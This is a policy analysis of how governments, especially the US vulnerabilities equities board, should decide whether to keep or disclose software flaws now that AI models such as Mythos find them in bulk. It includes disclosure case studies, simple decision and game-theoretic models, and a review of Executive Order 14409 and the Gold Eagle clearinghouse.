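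The American review board cannot learn from these percentages how likely a rival is to use a particular flaw, because they cover only published flaws and only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. If a foreign service uses a zero-day against ten diplomats, the attack will probably not be counted. Buckeye, the Chinese group that Symantec studied, was using NSA tools for more than a year before the public knew those tools existed. The flaws an agency would most want to keep are also unusual, since most published flaws are of no use to a spy. The 1.3% average covers tens of thousands of mostly minor flaws, and the rate could be far higher for the few dozen that give someone control of a phone or a firewall.

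### How PHP's maintainers and OpenAI coordinated a fix

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of websites. In 2026 researchers found two critical flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found one with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* adds that researchers using AI took two weeks to build working exploits from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers.

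Two separate teams found Calif's flaw, so anyone who had been keeping it secret would have lost exclusive use of it. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called it one of the most consequential security discoveries AI had yet made.

PHP's maintainers acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released the patches on 21 October, according to a timeline from the software developer Simon Willison (2026). During that month, they wrote the fix while OpenAI, Wiz, the web company Cloudflare and others tested it and prepared protections. OpenAI says the whole effort took about two months. It then proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws of this kind. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the plan.

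In the first stage, the maintainers and a few researchers confirm the flaw, write a patch, and use AI models to look for ways around it and for similar mistakes nearby. In the second, they share details of the flaw with organisations that can protect many others. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, and a security company might write filters that block the attack before it reaches a website. The third stage involves governments. In the fourth, once the patch and its release date are settled, the maintainers warn a wider group of distributors and operators. The fifth stage, after the patch is released, is helping people install it.

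The plan deals with the problem that a patch reveals the flaw. If Cloudflare can block the attack on the day the patch appears, the owner of a small website has more time to update. The maintainers decide which organisations to tell early, based on how many people each one protects, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep the flaw secret.

Warning more organisations also raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking the flaw, telling ten of them carries about a 10% risk, and telling 50 about 39%. China's reporting rules might also oblige some of them to pass it on if they supply products there.

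Ezra and Zhang say the PHP flaws leaked before the patch. Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and its security chief, CJ Moses, reported an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the disclosure. Ezra and Zhang put the first attempts 12 hours before "the fix", presumably meaning the corrected code rather than the released update. Attackers had working control programs within three days.

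*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is probably true, but the attackers still had several days in which nobody could install an update. Amazon's decoys record only the attacks that reach them, so a service that had found the flaws earlier and used them on chosen targets could easily have avoided the decoys.

Governments told of a flaw before it is patched could exploit it themselves, a risk that Zorz's summary does not mention. For PHP, OpenAI and its partners briefed several American bodies, including CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, as well as international partners. Those bodies can warn hospitals and power companies. But the same governments employ hackers, and the American charter would let an agency use the flaw without review because PHP's maintainers already knew about it. Nobody has reported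 that any agency did so. A rule that governments may use such early warnings only for defence would be an obvious addition.

OpenAI left some questions open, such as how long to wait before disclosure and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to break into their own machines that they can no longer log in to, and then fix that same flaw.

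Handling two flaws in PHP took several companies and government offices two months of work. OpenAI expects similar discoveries to "increase sharply in the coming months". Such an effort can work for the few flaws that affect most of the internet, but nobody could repeat it for each of Glasswing's 23,000 findings.

### Whether removing one flaw makes a difference

Even when disclosure goes perfectly, it removes only one flaw. Eric Rescorla's 2004 argument that patches do harm by revealing flaws to attackers rested partly on this. If the software contains a great many other flaws, a patch prompts attacks on those who are slow to install it but leaves attackers with nearly as many ways in as before.

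The security analyst Dan Geer, who then worked for In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, took up the same question at the Black Hat conference in 2014. He credited Schneier with asking whether flaws are sparse or dense. Geer said that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but nobody would notice the removal of one out of six thousand. He hoped flaws were scarce enough for the US government to outbid everyone else for them and publish them all, which would wipe out its adversaries' stocks. If flaws were too plentiful, the policy would only waste money.

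A rival's chance of getting into a product depends heavily on how many flaws remain in it. Suppose the rival has an independent 10% chance of having found each flaw and needs only one to get in. If n flaws remain, the chance that it has found at least one is 1 − 0.9^n.

| Flaws left in the product | Chance the rival has at least one |
|---|---|
| 600 | almost 100% |
| 60 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 6 | 47% |
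| 1 | 10% |

Fixing the first 540 flaws hardly affects the rival's chance of getting in, but fixing the next 54 halves it. An agency that disclosed a few flaws a year from a pool of 600 would see almost no benefit, and might reasonably side with Rescorla. A vendor whose AI models can remove nearly all the flaws is in the situation Geer describes. The example understates the benefit of the early fixes, because people tend to find the easy flaws first, and a rival is more likely to have those.

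Rescorla and Geer may also have been counting different kinds of flaws. A browser can contain hundreds of flaws but very few that let an attacker take over an up-to-date phone without the owner touching anything. When an exploit combines several flaws, as attacks on Firefox usually must, patching one of them can undo months of a rival's work, even if many lesser flaws remain.

AI changes both sides of Rescorla's comparison. It makes attackers more likely to find an undisclosed flaw, especially one that many models find easily, which strengthens the case for disclosure. It also helps them work out an exploit from a published patch sooner, which weakens that case. The first change probably matters more for products that update themselves, and the second for equipment that goes years without an update.

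### Will the supply of exploits run out?

In August 2026 Matthew Green, the cryptographer who had analysed the Juniper back door, argued that AI could make flaws scarce where governments most want them. He expected major software to run out of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years. Ofonagoro (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. Police and spies turned to hacking tools when encryption kept them out of phones, and the companies that sell those tools need a steady supply of flaws. If Apple and Google can use AI to find and fix the flaws first, the tools stop working even though the encryption is no stronger.

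On this view, keeping flaws secret would soon be of little use, because the agency and any rival that held a flaw would lose it when the vendor's own model found it.

The change could be much slower if most flaws are still unreported. Suppose that for every flaw someone reports, 20 go unreported. Fixing the reported one would remove less than 5% of the total, and there would be about two million unreported flaws on top of the 100,000 published in 2026. Even if the number reported doubled every year, clearing them would take until 2030.

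Green's two-year forecast could still come true in that case, because it covers only a few major products whose makers can afford to search them repeatedly.

Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, agrees with Green about the direction and describes a move from sparse to dense discovery. When people searched only a little of the code, two searchers seldom found the same flaw, and many flaws remained. As models search nearly all of it, defenders can find most of what attackers would find. But he expects trouble in 2026 and 2027, because patches reach users slowly. Schneier also predicts that the number of known flaws will rise and then fall, but he does not guess when. He argues in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that defenders with AI will eventually have the advantage over attackers with AI.

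New code is the main reason to doubt this optimism. AI lets people write far more software, and some of it will contain flaws. Suppose developers add 100 flaws to a product every year and find and fix half of those present. The number of flaws settles at 200. If AI raises the share they fix to 90%, it settles at about 111. But if AI also triples the number of new flaws, it settles at about 333, and the product is less secure than it was before AI.

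Developers can avoid this by having a model search new code before they release it, which keeps many flaws out of released software. Large vendors probably will. The core of a phone's operating system also changes less than the apps that run on it, so Green's prediction is most believable for phones, which are what police and spies most want to open. It is least believable for what Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* calls "instant software", programs that an AI writes for one user, who may soon discard them. Outside researchers will never look at most of these programs, so a spy who finds a flaw in one may well be the only person who knows of it, though the flaw opens only one target.

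Old and neglected machines would still give intelligence agencies a way in, as the servers left open to Heartbleed did for years. The American review board therefore has to judge how scarce flaws are product by product. Disclosing a flaw in an up-to-date iPhone may take away one of a rival's few ways in, but disclosing one in an old office router may achieve very little, because the router has many other flaws and its owner never updates it.

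Green welcomed safer software but worried about how governments would respond. The FBI stopped needing Apple's help with the San Bernardino iPhone once it could buy a tool to open it. If such tools disappear, governments may demand that companies build in access for them. TechCrunch's *How AI could make it harder for governments to use hacking tools* reports that others also expect new calls for back doors. Officials would presumably promise that only they could use the back door, because only they would hold the key. Juniper's customers had that kind of protection until an intruder changed the software so that a different key worked.

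## Calculating how long a flaw is worth keeping

The U.S. government's charter for disclosure decisions contains no formula for weighing whether to keep a flaw. Even a simple formula shows how much that decision depends on how soon a rival gets the same flaw. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no agency has said it uses one like it.

### One more month

Suppose an agency holds a flaw and must decide whether to keep it for another month. Five quantities matter:

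- v, the value of the intelligence the flaw yields in a month
- q, the chance that a rival already holds the flaw
- d, the harm that such a rival does in a month
- h, the chance that a rival without the flaw acquires it during the month, by finding, stealing, buying or capturing it
- D, the total damage if that happens

If a rival already has the flaw, another month of secrecy costs d. If no rival has it, the month costs D with probability h. The agency should keep the flaw for another month only if

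v > qd + (1 − q)hD.

The charter includes questions about the same factors: a flaw's value (v), the harm it could do (d and D) and the chance that others will get it (h).

Let a month of intelligence be worth 1 and D be 100, so the damage would cancel out 100 months of intelligence. If the agency is sure no rival has the flaw, q is 0 and the rule becomes 1 > 100h. The break-even h is 1% a month, or about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). The table applies this rule to the rates measured before AI, to the invented 5% yearly risk of theft, and to a much higher rate.

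| Chance that a rival acquires the flaw | h, per month | Expected damage per month | Decision if D = 100 | Break-even D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND's lowest rate) | 0.49% | 0.49 | Keep | 205 |
| 10.4% a year (the same, plus theft) | 0.91% | 0.91 | Keep | 110 |
| 12.7% a year (Harvard's revised rate) | 1.13% | 1.13 | Disclose | 89 |
| 20% a year (Harvard's withdrawn top rate) | 1.84% | 1.84 | Disclose | 54 |
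| 46% a year | 5% | 5 | Disclose | 20 |

Researchers disagree about the rediscovery rate, and with these values the choice depends on which estimate is used. The calculation favours keeping the flaw at RAND's lowest rate and disclosing it at both Harvard rates.

### When a rival's model catches up

A decision to keep a flaw can become wrong within months, because h can jump. Suppose that at first only an American model can find the flaw, and h is 0.49%. After seven months, roughly the lag that IAPS estimated for Chinese models, a rival's model can find it too, and h rises to 5%. Keeping the flaw then brings 1 unit of intelligence and 5 units of expected damage each month.

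If the agency discloses the flaw at the end of month seven, it has gained 7 units of intelligence against about 3.4 of expected damage, a net gain of about 3.6. If it waits for the yearly review at month 12, the flaw spends five more months at the higher risk of 5% a month, and the chance that a rival acquires it in that time is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Those months add 5 units of intelligence and about 22 of expected damage, leaving a net loss of about 13.

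Even month seven is too late if the aim is to have machines patched before the rival catches up. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry average of 63 days for installing a patch. Before that, the vendor has to write the patch, which took Chromium's developers 81 days on average, and the American review can take about nine weeks. These steps add up to 207 days, or almost seven months, so the agency would have to submit the flaw almost as soon as it found it.

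Urgent cases move faster, as PHP's did, but a seven-month lead is clearly not seven months of safe spying.

### A rival that already has the flaw

So far q, the chance that a rival already holds the flaw, has been zero. Suppose instead that it is 10%, and that such a rival would do 10 units of harm a month. Then qd is 0.1 × 10, or 1, which cancels the whole value of the intelligence even before counting the chance that a rival acquires the flaw later. Including that chance, at the lowest rediscovery rate, brings the monthly total to 1.44.

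An agency also has to update q as time passes, even if it started at zero. Suppose a rival's chance of acquiring the flaw is 5.7% a year, and the agency would never notice if it did. After a year, q is 5.7%. The expected loss over the next month is then 0.057 × 10 for a rival that may already have the flaw, plus 0.943 × 0.49 for one that may still acquire it, or about 1.03 in all. A flaw that was worth keeping on the first day is no longer quite worth keeping at the first yearly review, though nothing visible has happened.

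Good monitoring changes this. If the agency would detect half of all such acquisitions, a year without detecting one leaves q at about 2.9% and the monthly cost at 0.77, so the agency can keep the flaw. The charter's criteria include whether the government or other defenders could detect others exploiting the flaw, though a careful rival may well escape notice.

### When disclosure also does harm

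The rule assumes that disclosure closes the flaw at once and hurts nobody. If patches reach only 42% of machines, as in the earlier example of slow patching, disclosure prevents about 42% of the expected damage. At Harvard's top rate of 20% a year, it prevents 0.77 a month instead of 1.84, which is less than the intelligence is worth. The rule can therefore favour secrecy for equipment that owners rarely update, at a rate that would favour disclosure for a browser.

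Disclosure can also cause damage by helping hackers attack customers who don't install the update. *Network Security*, an economic model by Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, centres on this problem. Suppose hackers would do 10 units of damage to unpatched machines after disclosure. If the flaw will come out eventually, waiting mostly postpones that damage, so only part of the 10 units counts in favour of secrecy.

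Waiting helps only to the extent that it leaves fewer machines exposed. If owners replace 2% of the old machines each month, a month's delay saves 0.2 units, and the break-even h rises from 1% to 1.2%. The agency can count the full 10 units as saved only if it can keep the secret until owners have replaced the last old machine.

The vendor's speed can also change. In the model from *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, vendors typically release patches later than is best for society, and a shorter deadline before publication makes them release patches sooner. An agency can therefore make disclosure less harmful by pressing the vendor.

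### A shorter life favours earlier use

Researchers who have built fuller models disagree about what a government should do when its lead is short. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) asked when the holder of a "cyber resource", such as a zero-day exploit, should use it. They describe the resource by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it. Stealth, S, is the same chance if the holder does use it.

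The owner knows how much is at stake today but only the odds of what will be at stake later. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let u be the chance that this happens in a given year and G the average gain when it does. A gain a year from now counts for a fraction w of one today. The resource's value, V, is then

V = u(G + wSV) + (1 − u)wPV.

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the resource, collects the gain and may still have the resource afterwards. The second covers years in which the owner waits. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes, w is 0.9, and S is half of P.

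| Persistence | Best time to use the resource | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | On a roll of 4 or more | 7.69 |
| 80% | On a roll of 3 or more | 5.77 |
| 60% | On a roll of 2 or more | 4.87 |
| 40% | On any roll | 4.27 |

An owner can wait for something important if they expect the flaw to last, but should use it on almost anything if they expect to lose it soon. If h, the monthly chance of losing the flaw, is 5%, the flaw has a 54% chance of lasting a year. Solving the equation with that figure gives a threshold of 2.

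Axelrod and Iliev thought this explained Stuxnet. It needed four zero-days at once, so it probably had a short life, and the attackers had reason to hurry. Even at RAND's lowest rate, which gives each flaw a 94.3% chance of lasting a year, four flaws have only a 79% chance of all lasting that long if they are independent.

For ordinary browser flaws, they assumed persistence was close to 100%, citing a rediscovery rate of only 3% to 5% over three years. Harvard later reported rates of 10.8% and 14.0% for the same browsers, so the earlier estimate of how long such flaws stay exclusive was probably too high, even before AI.

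They also predicted that as more people searched for flaws, each flaw would last for less time, its owner would use it sooner and its price would fall. Prices have not fallen. In 2014 the most valuable exploits reportedly fetched over $100,000, while Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* puts browser exploits at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. A flaw's price depends on more than its expected life, and demand may have grown or browsers may have become harder to attack.

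For an equities board, the model has a more serious gap. It includes what the owner gains from an attack and what the attack may set off, but it leaves out the harm an open flaw does to the owner's own country while the owner waits, and it doesn't include disclosure as a choice. A government that only spied could follow the model, but it isn't enough for one that also has hospitals to protect.

### Stockpiling as a game between two states

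*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) included the harm that an open flaw does to society. In its first game, two states use the same software, and a state that finds a flaw either stockpiles it or discloses it. It does not know whether the other state found the flaw first. If either discloses, the vendor fixes the flaw and both score 0. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, the advantages cancel. Whenever the flaw stays open, each state also loses c, which represents crime and general insecurity.

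In this game, disclosure by both states is stable only if c is as large as the whole advantage. If China disclosed every flaw it found, any flaw still open would be one that China had missed, so the United States would do best to keep it.

The social cost, c, that the states will tolerate depends on the rediscovery rate, r. Given the payoffs, two equally skilled states both stockpile as long as c is no more than (1 − r)/(1 + r).

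| Chance that the other state also finds the flaw | Highest social cost at which both stockpile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 31% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 81% | 0.10 |

The 10% is close to the rate Moore and colleagues took from Ozment's data. The 31% and 81% are the shares of C and JavaScript flaws that a typical small model found in the test by Simecek and colleagues. These shares are only rough stand-ins for what a rival state would find, but they show how much a shift of that size matters. At 10%, both states keep their flaws even if insecurity cancels out most of what they gain, while at 81%, fairly small harm to society is enough to make one of them disclose.

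Only one of the two states discloses the flaws it finds, while the other keeps stockpiling. If they differ in skill, the weaker state is more likely to be the one that discloses. This still helps, because every flaw both states have found gets fixed, and only those found by the stockpiling state alone stay open.

The game simplifies a lot by assuming that vendors patch instantly, that there are only two states, and that neither responds to the other's past choices. Instant patching makes disclosure look better than it is. Ignoring past choices may also exaggerate how hard it is to cooperate, since real states could reward each other's restraint if they could observe it.

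### Disclosing while the lead lasts

Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort, a condition that AI makes easier to meet. Otherwise, the patch may give the hacker a flaw they would never have found. A hacker who can search easily will attack anyway, and the patch at least protects the users who install it.

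Landolt and colleagues extend this by adding an AI developer that decides who gets a new AI model first. They assume defenders must complete more steps than attackers, who only have to find the flaw and build an exploit. In their calculations, when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview at the same time, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were hardly better off. When defenders had Mythos for 24 weeks while attackers still had the previous model, the frequency fell back to 0.27.

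The 24-week figure is uncertain, because Landolt and colleagues got the models' abilities from five imaginary experts, all played by GPT-5.1, and chose the penalty for delay themselves. The direction of the result is more believable, because it follows from the defenders' longer list of tasks. It is also a problem for NOBUS, because a head start protects people only if somebody uses it to patch, and an agency that uses it to spy takes those weeks away from patching.

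If exclusivity is short, Axelrod and Iliev's model favours using a flaw sooner, while the other models mostly favour disclosing it sooner. The simple rule still allows keeping a flaw in special cases where D is small, as with a flaw in a Russian missile system, or h stays low, as with a weakness that needs a secret key. A flaw in a popular browser would need to yield exceptional intelligence to be worth keeping.

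### Use it or lose it

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Joyce (2026) wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that every repository of code people rely on had become "a liability with a clock on it". Anyone keeping a flaw in that code secret also has limited time to use it. *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, predicted that AI would find and patch exploits that governments had kept for years, and that every serious intelligence service would scramble for new access.

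A forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, raises the possibility that they would also rush to use the exploits they still had, but gives two reasons for doubt. Mythos may not find the kinds of flaws that agencies value most, and an important target may be worth waiting for despite the risk. Axelrod and Iliev's equation partly supports the second reason. If die rolls of 1 to 6 carry stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with a 54% chance of keeping the flaw for a year should still wait for a roll of at least 3.

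The post also suggests that agencies expecting AI to find new flaws will feel less urgency about the old ones. The opposite could also happen, since an agency that can easily replace an exploit has less reason to save it.

There is too little public data to settle this yet. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the companies in Project Glasswing together have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in half a year. Chance could easily move that total by about ten in either direction, so a rush that raised it by 40% might look like random variation.

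Rushing to use a flaw can backfire for a government that counts damage at home. At the 1% risk of capture per target used earlier, the risk of giving away the exploit rises from 2% to 18% if the agency attacks 20 targets instead of two. With D at 100, the extra 18 attacks add about 16 units of expected damage, so they would have to bring in more than 16 months' worth of ordinary intelligence to be worthwhile. The agency could reduce the damage by using the flaw briefly on its most important targets and then disclosing it, an option that Daniel's 2014 questions included.

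Hurried operations can also go wrong. Axelrod and Iliev note that Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which hit 30,000 workstations, used code with mistakes that suggested haste. Stuxnet's code spread beyond its target even though its makers took great care. Neither case shows a state rushing because it was about to lose a flaw, but both suggest that rushing for that reason would be risky.

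In a second game, Moore and colleagues let the states attack, and if both find the same flaw, the first to attack with it wins. If the states are equally skilled, a state that would win that race only a quarter of the time does better to disclose once its rival has more than a 50% chance of finding the same flaw. The faster state does better to attack whenever the chance of rediscovery is below 100%. A short lead may therefore push slow, cautious states to disclose and fast ones to attack. The game overstates the appeal of attacking because attacks always succeed and nobody retaliates.

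### Guessed inputs

The obvious objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the inputs. Axelrod and Iliev themselves thought the greatest need was for a better way to estimate what an attack would gain and lose.

The board can often decide without a precise estimate of D. The last column of the first table gives the largest D at which keeping the flaw makes sense. At RAND's lowest rate, the board only has to judge whether a leak would do more damage than 205 months of this intelligence is worth. When h reaches 5% a month, the limit falls to 20 months, so people who disagree about whether D is 50 or 150 would still agree to disclose.

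That works badly when D, the damage, could be almost anything. Market prices give a floor for v, the monthly value of the intelligence, since a buyer presumably expects to get its money's worth. An exploit that costs $2 million and lasts 6.9 years costs about $24,000 a month. If v is that low, keeping the flaw breaks even when D is 205 times as much, or about $5 million. The attacks that used EternalBlue did billions of dollars of damage. If acquiring a flaw always led to $5 billion of damage, the intelligence would have to be worth about $24 million a month to justify keeping it.

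But it rarely leads to a disaster on that scale. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Google's count of 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and argues that known flaws and late patching remain central to attacks on companies. If one acquisition in a hundred ends in a $5 billion disaster, the average damage is $50 million, and the intelligence has to be worth about $240,000 a month to justify keeping the flaw. An intelligence agency could plausibly claim that a good exploit is worth that much. The result depends mostly on how common such disasters are, and there have been too few to measure that.

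### Damage that falls on other people

D also depends on whose losses the agency counts. Suppose that, of the 100 units of damage, 10 would fall on the agency itself, 50 on other Americans and 40 on people abroad. At a 20% yearly risk, the expected monthly damage is 0.18 to the agency, 1.1 to the United States as a whole and 1.84 to the world. An agency that counted only its own losses would keep the flaw until h reached 10% a month, while a board that counted every American's losses would disclose it.

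Moore and colleagues model the same problem in their game as a social cost that commanders set too low, and suggest lobbying or a public campaign to correct it. Giving the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security votes on the board is a stronger remedy, provided the flaw reaches the board and those departments can judge the NSA's estimate of v.

The 40 units of damage that fall abroad have no such advocate. The charter covers other countries through their relations with the United States, so WannaCry's disruption of British hospitals would count mainly as a diplomatic problem. At Harvard's revised rate of 12.7% a year, the expected monthly damage is 1.13 units to the world but only 0.68 to Americans. A board that counted only American losses would therefore keep a flaw that it would disclose if it counted foreign losses too.

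## AI-found flaws in the US process, and proposals to change it

The board can weigh losses at home or abroad only for flaws that agencies bring to it. In 2026 several news outlets reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds thousands of software flaws. Neither the NSA nor the White House appears to have said publicly whether flaws the agency finds with the model go through the equities process.

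### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

Most of the public information comes from unnamed people. In April two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and people familiar with the matter confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that the agency had access, according to Government Executive (2026). These separate reports make the access fairly certain, but what the agency does with the model is less clear.

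*NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the NSA had tried Mythos on Microsoft software and compared it with its other tools. The model's speed impressed the agency. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws Mythos had found, or whether the NSA already knew about them. Whether it knew matters a lot for NOBUS, because if Mythos found flaws that the NSA was already keeping, a commercial model then available to about 40 organisations had rediscovered part of the agency's stock.

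In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Paganini (2026) writes in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only set up and adapt the model. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. Semafor's statement that the agency was "apparently using it for offensive purposes" goes slightly beyond this evidence.

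The NSA needed an explicit exception to keep using Mythos, because the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its products. The NSA presumably values the model highly.

Officials have been more open about defensive use. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that officials confirmed a test in which Mythos found flaws in classified systems. The government can repair a flaw in a system that only it uses. But if the flaw is in a commercial component, the government has the usual choice between telling the vendor and keeping the flaw secret.

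Morgan Adamski warned in April of a coming debate over whether to disclose AI-found flaws or keep them for offence, according to *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an unsigned news digest. Any such debate among officials has been private.

### A monthly board and thousands of flaws

The White House wrote the charter to handle a small number of flaws. If the board reviewed about 100 in 2015, as a press report suggested, that was about eight a month, so an eight-hour monthly meeting would have allowed about an hour for each. If an agency with a good AI model submitted 1,000 a month, the same meeting would allow about 29 seconds for each.

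In practice the problem would be milder, because the board need only discuss flaws on which agencies disagree. If they dispute 5% of the 1,000, the board has almost ten minutes for each of those 50. Agencies can also send some flaws straight to vendors under the exemption for researchers who intend to disclose quickly, though it is unclear whether an NSA search with Mythos would qualify.

Most of the work would then fall on the agencies' experts, who have five business days to respond. If Treasury staff need an hour to judge each flaw, 1,000 a month would occupy six or seven people full-time. A large department could spare them, but under the U.S. government's charter, only agencies that have claimed an equity (a stake in the decision) need to agree to a recommendation. A department too busy to respond has not claimed one, so a recommendation to keep a flaw could pass unopposed.

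An agency might also avoid submitting flaws by not checking whether they are exploitable, since the charter counts only exploitable flaws as zero-days. AI searches produce long lists of possible flaws, and an agency could leave most of its list unchecked until it wanted to break into a particular product.

The yearly review is also too slow if a rival's model catches up in about seven months. The board could schedule an earlier review if it expected a strong new Chinese model in the spring, but the public text doesn't require it to.

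### When somebody else already knows

AI brings many more flaws under the exemption for "publicly known" flaws, which covers any flaw the vendor knows about. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, reports that by 22 May Anthropic had formally told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. The maintainers knew about the other 455, so a US agency that learned of any of them could have used it without asking the board.

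Microsoft's products show how awkward the rule has become. In mid-May, according to ProPublica, the company was rushing to fix weaknesses that Mythos was finding in its code. The NSA had been running the same model on Microsoft software at about the same time. Under the rule, any flaw that both found became "publicly known" as soon as Microsoft found it, even though no customer had a patch. The NSA could not be sure which flaws Microsoft had found unless Microsoft told it, and asking about a particular flaw would reveal it to Microsoft. The public text does not specify how certain an agency must be that the vendor knows about a flaw.

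Ofonagoro warned that agencies could compete with the AI systems vendors use to remove flaws, but in this case the agency and the vendor seem to have been using the same system.

If Anthropic knows about a flaw in Windows and Microsoft does not, the flaw is not "publicly known", because Anthropic is not the vendor, so an agency that discovers it should still submit it. The charter also covers contractors. If an engineer on contract finds a flaw while working for the NSA, the agency would struggle to argue that the government had not discovered it. Nobody has published the terms on which Anthropic's engineers work at the NSA.

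Such a flaw is a poor candidate for NOBUS in any case. Paganini reports that by June about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including Australia's signals intelligence agency. Curry adds that at least one unauthorised group had reportedly gained access too.

AI could make it easier for agencies to use secrecy agreements to avoid the board's review. A contractor could spend a few thousand dollars on AI searches, then sell the flaws it finds to an agency under a contract that forbids disclosure. The agency might claim the exemption for partner agreements, even though it could have found the same flaws by running the same model itself. An AI developer could also require an agency, by contract, to disclose what the model finds. Outsiders would not know which kind of contract an agency had signed.

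### When a search can be repeated

The charter's definition of "newly discovered" is also a poor fit for flaws found by AI. It covers both newly found zero-days and "new zero-day vulnerability information", however old the flaw is, so a 27-year-old flaw that a model finds today counts as new.

Suppose the board agreed in January to keep a flaw, and in June a model that anyone can download finds it. The government already knew about the flaw, but the ease of finding it is new, and one could reasonably call that "new zero-day vulnerability information" and reopen the case. The public text also allows an agency that wants to keep the flaw to read the phrase more narrowly and wait for the yearly review.

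A more basic difficulty is that an agency with a good model may not need to keep many flaws. Paganini cites Anthropic's figures for one difficult Linux target, for which Mythos found a flaw and built a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. An agency could look for a flaw on Monday, use it on Wednesday and submit it on Thursday, up to four weeks before the board next meets. The charter's public text does not forbid this, so the agency could do a lot of hacking before the board hears about it.

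### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The government has responded to AI-found flaws mainly by building a system to repair them. Thirty-five members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked the national cyber director on 13 May 2026 for a plan to handle the coming surge of such flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. In the letter, published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), they also asked that trusted defenders get wider access to the new models.

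President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, giving the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the Treasury had to consult the national cyber director and the directors of the NSA and CISA. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as Gold Eagle's managers.

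If an electricity company's AI model finds a flaw in a program that runs power stations, the company can voluntarily report it through VINCE, the database at Carnegie Mellon University. Software checks whether anyone has already reported the flaw and how urgent it looks. Engineers from government and industry then confirm the flaw and help fix it, and Gold Eagle tells other operators what to do. Officials told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that they would also use models such as Mythos to search for flaws themselves.

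Some experts doubt that the government needed to do this. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already "doing a great job" and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had put in charge of such warnings. Katie Moussouris pointed out that the Treasury lacks the trust that researchers have built with CISA and Carnegie Mellon over decades. She also thought coordinating searches would work only for "people inside the tent", since researchers elsewhere will scan what they like.

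Moussouris still saw "real value" in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and gets fixes to everyone affected, if the government runs it well. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought telling people about a flaw and how to respond was an important job for government. Operators of old industrial equipment might benefit most, because they often cannot install a patch and need advice on other ways to protect themselves.

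Gold Eagle could also help the equities board estimate how often different parties find the same flaw, though nobody seems to have proposed this. Its staff have to record when two parties report the same flaw so that they can remove duplicates. If 1,000 reports describe only 600 different flaws, AI users are finding many of the same ones. With the details of each match, the board could estimate this rediscovery rate separately for browsers and industrial controllers. The figures still wouldn't include flaws found by a Chinese agency that reports nothing.

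Other parts of the order let the government learn earlier what new models can do. *Policy Pulse* describes a classified process, run by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, for measuring models' hacking ability, and a voluntary arrangement for government access up to 30 days before a model's release. The NSA could therefore learn that a new model finds one of its secret flaws before the public can use the model. But the ordinary equities process can take nine weeks, so the board might still be deliberating when the model is released.

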